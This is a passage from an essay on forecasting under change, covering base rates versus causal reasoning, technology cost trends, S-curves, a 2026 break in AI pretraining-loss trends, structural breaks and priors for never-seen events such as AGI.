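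The policy change breaks the plotted line but not the equation. An economist who knew about expectations could have forecast the line's failure, much as Yudkowsky's engineers forecast a new machine from its parts. But the equation's 0.5 can change too. If general inflation becomes more erratic, producers will attribute more of any price rise to it and respond less.

The Lucas critique shows that a regularity can shift under a new policy, not that it must. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) includes the objection that Lucas's example excludes by assumption every source of disequilibrium except one kind of missing information. The US Federal Reserve provided a test in 1979, when it changed its policy sharply to bring inflation down. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on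 the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. One plausible reason is that bond traders revise their expectations within days, while firms and unions set prices and wages for months or years. Someone who had discarded both relationships in 1979 would have been wrong about the Phillips curve for about three years.

People's responses can also keep a pattern going. A commenter in the *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* debate suggested that inventions such as the aeroplane left long-run growth on trend because people adapted to them. So a forecaster who expects people to respond still has to work out which way and how fast the rate will move.

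### Futures without usable probabilities

The economist Frank Knight made a stronger claim in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker loses a fairly constant share of bottles to bursting and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called such measurable chance "risk". A manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory has no record of sufficiently similar decisions to consult, and Knight called this "uncertainty". He accepted that business people still make estimates, and even judge how likely those estimates are to be right, but he did not think statistics could supply either figure.

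John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the distinction in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They discuss the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan where American officials thought Osama bin Laden might be living. Advisers gave President Obama probabilities that ranged from 40 percent or lower to 95 percent, and he called it fifty-fifty. Kay and King take him to have meant that he did not know. They argue that in such cases giving a probability hides how little people know, and that decision makers should ask what is going on and choose a plan that would work under several answers. Yudkowsky took a similar position on the arrival of AI in 2005, when he wrote that no outside view of it existed and that anyone who tried to put a number on the date would fail.

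The claim is convincing for open-ended questions, since nobody can give a probability to an invention that nobody has imagined, but less convincing for precise ones. Nobody can list the possible answers to "What will replace the smartphone?", but "Will a fusion plant supply a national grid by 2040?" has only two, and an investor in fusion has to act as if each has some probability. Whether such probabilities are usable can partly be tested. If forecasters answer many one-off questions and their average Brier score is reliably below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, their forecasts carry information.

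### Replies from the defenders of base rates

Hanson's main reply is that causal stories introduce bias. He quoted a 2002 review by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which described how people absorbed in scenarios too easily find support for far-fetched predictions. Entrepreneurs, for example, are often far more hopeful than the success rates of new businesses justify. Hanson wondered whether people overestimate technical change for the same reason, imagining the steps towards an invention instead of asking how long similar inventions took. He thought inside views were so often bad that even a crude outside view was typically a big improvement, and noted that simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition.

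This is a serious objection to detailed causal forecasts, including any that give a date for self-improving AI. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's claim that progress would speed up by some unknown amount. It also doesn't supply a reference class when people can't agree on one, and linear formulas have mostly been shown to work on repeated tasks, where nobody disputes the method. Hanson is not certain of his own reference class either. In a comment on *The Weak Inside View*, he gave a probability between a quarter and a half that the historical series of growth accelerations would not continue roughly as before.

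Another reply is that deciding whether cases have the "same causes" requires judgment. Hanson pointed out that a hammer may resemble a mask as a wall decoration but not as something to carry in a toolkit. Every comparison keeps some features and ignores others. Hanson preferred categories that economists had tested over decades to those Yudkowsky had devised himself. A commenter on *in defense of the outside view* argued that all views are outside views, because causal knowledge also comes from past regularities.

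Yudkowsky can concede most of this, since his engineers also relied on past experience of screws and fuel. He drew a narrower distinction between predicting from similar cases and predicting from known causes. One person predicts that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other people have. Another has never seen anyone drink it, but knows how such molecules act on the body and can work out that it will disrupt the signals from nerves to muscles. The second kind of prediction doesn't need a class of hemlock drinkers, so it is still possible when the whole case is new.

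The reply does weaken the argument in everyday use, because anyone who wants to dismiss a bad record can claim that the causes are different this time. Managers called 59 information technology projects unique, and researchers found a precedent for every one. A claim that the causes have changed therefore needs a specific mechanism, with evidence from outside the forecaster's own plans. Builders of solar farms could point to identical factory-made panels. "We have better programmers" is much weaker, since the managers of the late projects probably believed the same.

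Tetlock argues that nobody can score a vague forecast, so the people who make one never find out that they were wrong. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner describe how CIA analyst Sherman Kent's team reported in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the members what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. "Progress ought to speed up" is also too vague to score unless it includes an amount and a date.

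Yudkowsky could fix part of this by giving, for example, an 80 percent chance that a quantity will be above its trend forecast in a stated year. Tetlock's reply does not justify using the old base rate, because a precise number from the wrong reference class is still wrong. But it does mean that people who forecast from causes can't claim success with forecasts that fit almost any outcome. One scored forecast would prove little for either side, as with the bet on Maxwell's survival, so a fair comparison needs many forecasts made before the outcomes are known.

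## The case for using trends as the reference class

Records of technology costs allow something close to that comparison, because an analyst can pick any past year, hide the later figures and try to forecast them. The records also suggest a middle course between keeping old base rates and reasoning from causes. The argument is that levels such as prices go out of date quickly but rates of change last much longer, so forecasters should use a set of past changes as the reference class and expect the next change to resemble them.

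Suppose a device costs $100, and its price falls to $90, $82, $73, $67 and $60 over the next five years. The table compares the two standard benchmarks from the second year on. Each forecast starts from the previous year's price, and the trend forecast assumes that the price falls by 10 percent each year, as it did in the first.

| Year | Actual price | No-change forecast | Trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
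| 2 | $82 | $90 | $81 |
| 3 | $73 | $82 | $74 |
| 4 | $67 | $73 | $66 |
| 5 | $60 | $67 | $60 |

The no-change forecast is $6 to $9 too high every year, while the trend forecast is never off by much more than $1. A more literal base rate, the average of all earlier prices, does even worse than the no-change forecast, giving $82 for the fifth year.

### Moore's law and the experience curve

Gordon Moore of Intel made his prediction about transistors, but analysts now apply Moore's law to any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

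cost after *t* years = cost today × e^(−*μt*)

Here *μ* is the yearly rate of decline. At a rate of 0.10, cost falls by almost 10 percent a year, so $100 becomes $90 after one year and $37 after ten.

The formula for the experience curve, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, is:

cost = cost of the first unit × (units made so far)^(−*b*)

If cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, *b* is about 0.32. If production doubles every three years, cost falls about 7 percent a year, and a $100 item costs $41 after 12 years (four doublings). The two laws give the same answer as long as production keeps that pace. If it slows to one doubling every six years, the experience curve gives $64 after 12 years, while Moore's law still gives $41.

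Production has grown roughly exponentially for most technologies with good records, so past data rarely distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues compared the two in 2013 and wrote that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law "not far behind" (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size. A forecaster therefore loses little by using whichever series is available. The choice matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to subsidise production, because only Wright's law implies that building more units now will make later ones cheaper.

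### A test on 53 technologies

The most careful test of trend forecasting is *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From every possible year in each record, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

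Their model is a random walk with drift. It works on the logarithm of cost, so that equal steps are equal percentage changes:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change. The shocks accumulate, so after an unexpected price drop, the forecaster does not assume a return to the old trend line. Instead, the forecaster starts from the latest cost and applies the average change over the past five years.

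Forecasts go wrong in this model for two reasons. New shocks pile up, and the estimate of the drift is a little off, which matters more with each year ahead. With *m* years of past changes and a forecast *h* years ahead, the typical error is approximately

one year's typical shock × √(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

A forecast based on five years of data has a typical error 1.1 times the size of a typical yearly shock after one year, 5.5 times after ten years and 10 times after twenty. With 16 years of data, the twenty-year error drops to 6.7 times.

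The actual errors grew with forecast distance as this formula predicts, but their squares were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to good and bad years coming in runs. They chose the strength of those runs to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is weak evidence. The match in how errors grew over 20 years is better evidence, because a single value for that strength had to fit every distance.

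Farmer and Lafond also found that forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record of past data from 4 years to 16, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. This suggests that rates of change last, because if a technology's drift changed often, old data would mislead and forecasts from short records would be the most accurate. At long range, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

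The formula also shows when a trend forecast should beat a no-change forecast. Future shocks add the same error to both. The trend forecast also has an error from misjudging the drift, and the no-change forecast has one from ignoring it. Comparing these two errors shows that the trend forecast is more accurate, on average, once the record is longer than (yearly shock ÷ drift)² years. The table applies this rule to four technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates on the logarithmic scale.

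| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Typical yearly shock | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | less than 1 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | about 2 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | about 16 |
| Corn (US) | 0.02 | 0.17 | about 72 |

Runs of good and bad years roughly double these figures. Even so, the trend forecast needs only a few years of data for a fast-improving technology, but may need a lifetime's worth for a crop. So rapid, steady change makes trends more useful as a reference class. It also makes forecasts less exact. Farmer and Lafond found that the fastest-improving technologies had the largest shocks.

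The central forecast for solar power comes from its own history. The record of 53 technologies shows how far such forecasts tend to miss, and so how wide the range around this one should be. This use of other technologies is the part of the method that most resembles a reference class in Flyvbjerg's sense.

### Solar modules, batteries and nuclear power

In 1956 a solar panel cost $256 per watt of capacity, according to Farmer and Lafond. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. After inflation, the price of solar had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while coal cost about as much as it had in 1890. A no-change forecast would have worked well for coal and badly for solar, and anyone with the two price histories could have known this in advance.

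Comparing current prices can mislead in the same way. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 but was not getting cheaper. If solar's cost kept falling at its usual rate, the two would cost the same after about 11 years.

Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar modules would cost about 15 cents a watt in 2030, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2 cents to $1.20. They gave about a 5 percent chance that the price would be higher than in 2013. Such a wide range would be hard to prove wrong, but prices have fallen faster than the central forecast. It implied about 27 cents for 2024, when Chinese factories were selling modules for around 10 cents.

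Batteries have followed a similar path. In an annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF, the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from more than $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, an average decline of about 14 percent a year. The price rose about 7 percent in 2022, when lithium became expensive, but a forecaster who took that rise for the end of the trend would have been wrong within a year.

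Experts have often done worse than such simple formulas. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts made with Moore's and Wright's laws from similar starting points in the past, with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost more often, and their central forecasts were closer. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas, which suggests overconfidence given their results for 2019.

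Nearly all the forecasts underestimated progress, including those from the formulas. The six cases amount to fewer than six independent tests because they come from a single period in which several related energy technologies all did well. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers makes the same point and calls for more studies.

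*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that the standard energy models have systematically underestimated renewable deployment and overestimated its costs. Farmer and Lafond give the example of an International Energy Agency scenario for rapid growth in renewables, in which solar panels produce 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050. Solar produced about 7 percent in 2024, according to the think tank Ember, and its share had nearly doubled in three years. Even at half that pace, it would pass 16 percent in the early 2030s.

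But Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth of solar energy as a simple trend, and found that it could supply 20 percent of all the energy people use by 2027. That greatly overestimated deployment. Solar supplied 7 percent of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, so solar supplied between 1 and 2 percent of the total. The trend forecast for cost had the opposite error, underestimating how fast solar would get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential.

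Nuclear power is the standard counterexample to the idea that new technologies get cheaper. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, two years before solar cells first powered a satellite. Since then, Farmer and Lafond report, the cost of nuclear electricity has generally risen by a factor of two or three. For several decades, American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

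The rise in nuclear costs is a serious problem for anyone who borrows a falling cost curve from other technologies, but less of one for someone who extends nuclear power's own record. That record showed rising costs, and extending it would have beaten official forecasts that kept predicting cheaper plants. A forecaster in 1960 had no such record to use. "New ways of generating electricity" would have looked like a sensible reference class for both solar and nuclear power, but it would have been badly wrong for at least one of them. Forecasters of hydrogen and carbon capture costs still face this difficulty because few plants exist.

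### Trends that people forget

Famous trends are famous because they lasted. Suppose 100 technologies start out improving steadily, and each trend has a 5 percent chance of ending in any year. About 36 will still be going after 20 years, and about 13 after 40. Someone who studies only those 13 will find that every trend that lasted 20 years went on for another 20, when in fact only 13 of the 36 did. Moore's law is good evidence that a trend can run for half a century, but it isn't evidence of how often trends last that long.

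The 53 technologies are a better sample than a list of famous ones, since Farmer and Lafond tested their method in every year of each record, including years when a trend changed. They say such breaks happen but are not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. However, they chose technologies mainly because data existed. Almost three quarters are chemicals and metals, and many of the chemical records come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which had built part of its business on the experience curve.

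A more important problem is that they dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. They judged this from the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. By the rule about drift and shocks, technologies like corn are the ones where the trend forecast does badly compared with a forecast of no change. The test therefore shows only how well trends predict the cost of technologies that turned out to improve, and a forecaster often has to decide whether a technology belongs in that group.

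### How often progress jumps

The research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies had broken from their earlier trends with a sudden leap, to help judge whether AI might do the same. It measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the record on some measure had risen by one unit a year and a new invention raised it by 150 units at once, the leap counted as 150 years.

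*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends and reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five more that brought between ten and a hundred years. The most extreme case reported by Discover was early nuclear weapons, with a leap of about 6,000 years. The discovery of high-temperature superconductors, starting in 1986, was another large leap.

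AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain large leaps, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of all trends have them. AI Impacts (2019) describes collecting about ninety suggestions of possible leaps, many of them from questions on Facebook and Quora and from personal contacts. According to Discover, AI Impacts also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. It treats the result as a loose upper bound on how often large leaps happen in similar trends.

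Even an upper bound is useful. If the 37 trends covered a century each on average, ten large leaps would come to about one per 370 years of trend, or a chance of under 3 percent in any given decade. The estimate is very rough, and it leaves out trends that slowed or stopped, which the survey was not designed to find. But it suggests that a forecaster who extends an ordinary trend by ten years should worry more about gradual error than about a sudden leap forward.

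The events that preceded past leaps can help a forecaster judge which trends are at risk. Fission was discovered in 1938, and physicists soon worked out how much energy it could release, so they had several years' warning before nuclear weapons made the history of chemical explosives irrelevant. Fission is the kind of changed cause that Yudkowsky had in mind, a specific mechanism supported by evidence that came from outside any bomb designer's plans. The superconductor discovery gave much less warning because it came from a class of ceramics where few physicists had been looking. Other leaps needed no new science. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was far larger than earlier ships mainly because its builders decided to make it so.

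### Calling the top of an S-curve

Few things grow exponentially for ever. New products, epidemics and populations often follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near a limit. In the usual version,

growth = rate × current size × (1 − current size ÷ limit)

While the size is small compared with the limit, the last bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The bracket falls to a half at the inflection point, the middle of the S, where absolute growth is fastest.

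Fitting an S-curve to the data is usually a poor way to predict where growth will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that S-curves fit past data well but forecast poorly unless the data already run from before the inflection point to after it, because early data contain almost no information about the limit. The table shows two S-curves that start at 1 with the same growth rate but have limits of 100 and 1,000, next to a quantity that doubles every period.

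| Period | Limit of 100 | Limit of 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

At period 3 the two S-curves differ by about 6 percent, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By period 10 one is more than five times the other. A forecaster who waits for the curves to separate clearly won't see it happen until the first is past its midpoint.

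Someone who expects growth to level off soon because all growth eventually does knows no more about the timing than someone who extends the trend. The trend forecast will usually do better for several years, then start to do much worse in the year growth turns.

Knowledge from outside the series can help forecasters judge a trend. Solar panels can't supply more than 100 percent of electricity, and electricity can't soon replace all other fuels, so Farmer and Lafond's trend for solar energy would have looked doubtful even in 2015. Gambhir (2021) lists similar limits on falling costs, including material shortages and physical limits on efficiency, and notes that a technology's learning rate may change as it matures. Forecasters can use such limits to estimate roughly how far a trend can go, but seldom to predict the year it will bend.

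### A trend that sped up in 2026

In a recent case from AI, a trend broke the other way. In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a large language model, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

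*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The analysis was done for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A forecast that extended the earlier trend from January 2026 would have been too high by about 0.10 by November, which is more than four years of progress at the earlier rate.

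A forecaster would want to know whether the break is real before relying on the new rate. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample was small. He also points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved a great deal through later stages of training.

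Loss leaves out the later stages of development, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes in presenting Anthropic's own loss figures. A break in the loss trend therefore need not mean a break in what the finished systems can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers found that two broad indices of AI capability had stayed on trend. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide the change in loss. Trend forecasts of AI benchmarks also depend on the choice of measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures.

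Whether the fast progress continues depends partly on its cause, which is disputed. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, much of the fast progress is a one-time catch-up. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research itself, the fast rate could continue or increase.

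The two explanations lead to different forecasts for the next year. Extending the old rate gives a fall of 0.022, and extending the new one gives 0.156. Averaging over the whole record, as Farmer and Lafond did with their longer samples, gives about 0.05. Their finding that longer records give better forecasts favours the average, but it came mostly from data on chemicals and metals, and a longer record helps only if the rate has stayed the same. The models that OpenAI trains in 2027 will help decide between the explanations, because if gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once the company has used up its backlog.

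## How much weight an old base rate deserves

The competing forecasts of OpenAI's pretraining loss all draw on the same 13 models and differ only in how much weight they give the older ones. Much of the dispute over base rates is about weights of this kind, and the right weights depend on three questions:

- **How fast do true rates move?** If they move slowly, an old record stays useful for decades.
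- **How reliable is reasoning about the case while things are changing?** Change makes the old record worse, but it may make the reasoning worse too.
- **Can anyone recognise a break early?** If so, forecasters can rely on a base rate until it breaks and then drop it.

Defenders of base rates expect conditions to change slowly and people to reason poorly. Yudkowsky thinks people can sometimes tell from the causes that a break is coming. People who extend trends expect levels to change quickly and rates of change to shift slowly. A calculation can show how far each view should move a forecast, but not which view is right.

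### Combining a base rate with a case estimate

Suppose a forecaster has a base rate and also a case estimate, meaning an inside view of the same quantity. If the two have unrelated errors, the most accurate way to average them is to give the case estimate this weight:

weight on the case estimate = *B* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

*B* is the variance of the class, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around the class average. *C* is the error variance of the case estimate, which the forecaster can work out from how far similar estimates missed in the past. The class average gets the rest of the weight.

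Suppose projects in a class lasted 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3 years. A team estimates that its project will take 2 years, and such estimates typically miss by 4 years. Squaring 3 and 4 gives *B* = 9 and *C* = 16, so the team's estimate gets a weight of 9 ÷ 25, or 0.36. The forecast moves 36 percent of the way from 10 years to 2, which gives 7.1 years.

If new tools have arrived since those projects finished, and the true average may have drifted by about 6 years, we add the square of that drift, 36, to *B*, which becomes 45. The weight on the team's estimate then rises to 0.74 and the forecast falls to 4.1 years, which is the arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's position.

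But the team has never worked with the new tools either. If its estimates now typically miss by 10 years instead of 4, *C* rises to 100, the weight drops to 0.31, and the forecast returns to 7.5 years.

| Situation | *B* | *C* | Weight on case estimate | Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 9 | 16 | 0.36 | 7.1 years | 2.4 years |
| The class has drifted | 45 | 16 | 0.74 | 4.1 years | 3.4 years |
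| The class has drifted and estimates are worse | 45 | 100 | 0.31 | 7.5 years | 5.6 years |

Rapid change justifies a larger departure from the base rate only if it makes the reference class less reliable by a greater amount than it does reasoning about the specific case. For Apollo's engineers, the error in that reasoning, *C*, was tiny when they calculated the trajectory and large when they estimated the cost.

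The typical error in the last column matters as much as the forecast. It has more than doubled even for someone who ends up back at 7.5 years, so returning to that number doesn't mean the base rate is as reliable as before. After a big change, a sound forecast is often close to the old one but has a much wider range.

The formula has two conditions that forecasters often break. First, the estimates must err in both directions, so anyone using a consistently optimistic source, such as rail planners, should first correct for its average error. Second, the case estimate must not already include the base rate. A planner who has already adjusted an estimate for the past record will count that record twice by averaging again.

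Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, reached the same correction from the psychology of judgment, which moved the curriculum team's guess from 2 years to 7.2. They argued that people tend to skip this correction because they match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95 percent of recent books will probably predict sales in the top 5 percent, even though first impressions are a poor guide to sales.

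Their measure of reliability is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, which is the square root of the weight in the formula and equals 0.6 in the first row of the table. Estimates of this kind have a standard deviation of 5 years, so the team's estimate of 2 years is 1.6 standard deviations below the average of 10. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 3 years, so the outcome equally far below the average is 10 − 1.6 × 3 = 5.2 years. Moving 0.6 of the way from 10 to 5.2 gives 7.1 years again.

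The correlation comes from past cases, though, so it can go out of date along with the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that nobody has directly relevant data for long-range forecasting because the relevant distribution is of outcomes in the distant future. They also warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

One useful suggestion for new products is to forecast a different quantity. The cost of developing a novel product has no obvious reference class because such products differ so much, but the percentage by which it will exceed its budget does, since overruns depend on how realistic planners are. In terms of the formula, the forecaster is looking for a quantity with little drift. This approach has limits, because later figures on solar farms and nuclear waste show that overruns also depend on the technology.

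In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, Jackisch (2026), who works at the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, turned the idea into a rule for intelligence analysts. The analyst starts from the base rate and moves towards their own estimate, going farther the more confident they are in it. If the base rate for a coup is 10 percent, the analyst's own estimate is 60 percent, and their confidence justifies going 30 percent of the way, they would report 25 percent.

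Under Jackisch's rule, confidence depends on the amount of evidence, its quality, the analyst's expertise and how predictable the phenomenon is. Those are sensible guides to *C*, but they don't include the age of the base rate or how much the world has changed since anyone measured it. An analyst with thin evidence would therefore stay close to an obsolete base rate, which makes the rule better suited to coups than to new weapons.

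### How many years of history to use

Drift also affects how far back the class should reach. Suppose the true rate moves by a random step each year, of typical size *q*, and each year's observed figure misses the true rate by a typical amount *s*. A forecaster who averages the last *n* years has a squared error of about

*s*²/*n* + *q*²*n*/3

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the forecaster adds years, and the second is staleness, which grows. The latest step is missing from all *n* observations, so it enters the error at full size. A step halfway back is missing from only half of them, so it enters at half size, or a quarter when squared. The one-third is the average of these squares from the newest step to the oldest.

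The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

best *n* ≈ 1.7 × *s*/*q*

So if the rate drifts ten times as fast, the forecaster should use a tenth of the history.

In a class where 25 projects finish each year and about 40 percent fail, chance alone moves the yearly failure rate by about 10 percentage points. Forecasts are then most accurate with about 35 years of history if the true rate drifts by half a point a year, and with about three and a half years if it drifts by 5 points a year. The table shows the typical forecast error, in percentage points, using 4 or 35 years of history.

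| Yearly drift in the true rate | Using 4 years | Using 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 points | 7.6 | 17 |

Using too little history in a calm period adds 2.6 points to the error, while using too much in a fast-moving one adds more than 9. A forecaster who doesn't know the speed of drift should therefore lean towards the shorter record, at least if large errors matter most. Even with the best choice of record, a tenfold increase in drift roughly triples the error.

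Under this rule, narrow classes need a longer history. With only four projects a year, the yearly noise is about 24 points instead of 10, and the best history to use is about two and a half times as long. Narrowing a class to make its cases more alike therefore requires including older cases, which makes them less alike.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs kept improving as they lengthened the record to 16 years. If the rates of change varied in the way the formula assumes, the rule implies that the yearly noise was at least nine times the yearly drift. That is good evidence that those 53 rates of improvement changed slowly, but it is not evidence for or against sudden breaks.

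### What to do after a break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that forecasters should often keep some data from before a break, although the standard advice is to discard it all. Older data bias the forecast towards the old rate, but they also reduce noise. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are more useful when the break was small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the figures have become noisier. When the break is very large, or when the old figures were much noisier than the new ones, the forecaster should use only the new data.

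The class of 25 projects a year shows how small is small. Suppose it has 20 years of records from before a break. Averaging all the years together beats using only the new ones if the break was smaller than

*s* × √(1/old years + 1/new years)

With one year of new data, the old data still improves the forecast of a failure rate if the rate has changed by less than about 10 points, as in a fall from 40 to 32 percent.

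| Years since the break | Old data help if the break was under | A standard test usually needs a break of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 5.5 points | 11 points |
| 16 | 3.4 points | 6.7 points |

The formula above equals one standard error, and the last column uses the usual threshold for statistical significance, about two standard errors. When a break falls between the two figures in a row, the old data already make forecasts worse, but a careful statistician would probably not yet conclude that a break had occurred. A forecaster who waits for proof of a break will therefore keep using the old rate too long.

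Requiring less evidence to declare a break in a base rate produces more false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly signals a break 5 percent of the time, and an analyst runs it every year on a rate that never changes. If each year's result is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years is 64 percent. The rise in battery prices in 2022 was a false alarm of this kind.

How far to trust a claim that a series has broken depends partly on how often such series break. Suppose that 2 series in 100 have really broken, and that a statistical test catches both but also flags 5 percent of the other 98. Only 2 of the 7 or so alarms are real. Now suppose the analyst tests only series where someone has already found a mechanism that could change the rate, and that half of those have broken. Then about 95 percent of alarms are real. Causal reasoning is valuable here for deciding which alarms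 to believe, a more modest role than Yudkowsky gives it. Someone who knew about fission in 1939 couldn't have predicted the yield of the first bomb from that alone, but had good reason to believe the first surprising figure.

Some statistical tests for breaks, such as one from 1960, require the analyst to know the date of the suspected break, but others, such as the Cusum test of 1975, don't. A Cusum test adds up a model's errors and signals a break when the running total gets further from zero than it normally would by chance. Pesaran and Timmermann, in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*, proposed running the test backwards from the newest data to find how far back the present pattern reaches.

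Even so, estimates of when a break happened and how big it was are usually poor, so the 2006 paper recommends methods that don't depend on them. One is to find which of several lengths of history would have forecast the most recent data best, and use that one. Another is to make a forecast from each length and average them, either equally or with more weight on the lengths that have forecast well. Using the single best length suits a large, obvious break, but averaging probably suits small breaks better. Both methods need some data from after the break, and Pesaran and Timmermann's analysis assumes that no further break happens during the forecast period.

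### Events that have never happened

Someone forecasting the first fusion power plant has no successes to average. The classic tool is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and that before any observations every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* trials without a success, the rule gives the next trial a chance of

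1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure. After fifty years without the event, it therefore gives a 1 in 52 chance that the event happens next year. The chance that it doesn't happen in the next ten years is the product of the yearly chances of failure, each updated for the years before it. That product is 51 in 61, which leaves a 10 in 61 chance, or about 16 percent, that the event happens within the decade.

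Laplace's rule of succession is better than giving an event zero probability just because it has not happened yet. But Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out serious faults. Before any trials, and with each trial lasting a year, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten years, which is far too high for an ambitious research project. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year chance is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

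The rule also depends only on the length of the record, so in 1902 it would have treated flying machines much like perpetual motion machines.

Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the starting chance. If the first trial has a chance of 1 in *N*, then after *n* failures the next trial has a chance of

1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here *v*, the number of "virtual successes", sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers a value of about 1. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

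The starting chance comes from reference classes, ideally several. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. For its reference classes, he considered technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. One of his lists has 11 major advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. From such classes he chose a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central figure of 1 in 300. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three.

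With *N* at 300, the 64 years without AGI from the field's founding in 1956 to 2020 lower its yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. So a long record of failure is strong evidence against an event only if people had reason to expect it sooner. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would take centuries learned little from its absence by 2020.

What counts as a trial matters much more when effort is growing. Suppose researchers have put 1,000 units of work into a problem over 50 years without success, and funders will pay for 500 more next year. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 52 chance of success next year. If each unit of work is a trial, the chance of at least one success next year is 500 ÷ (1,000 + 500 + 1), or about 1 in 3.

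The two counts differ only because effort jumped. If funders paid for only 20 units, as in an average year, both counts would be about 2 percent. Years are a good unit only while effort is steady, and effort often surges when a new technology attracts money.

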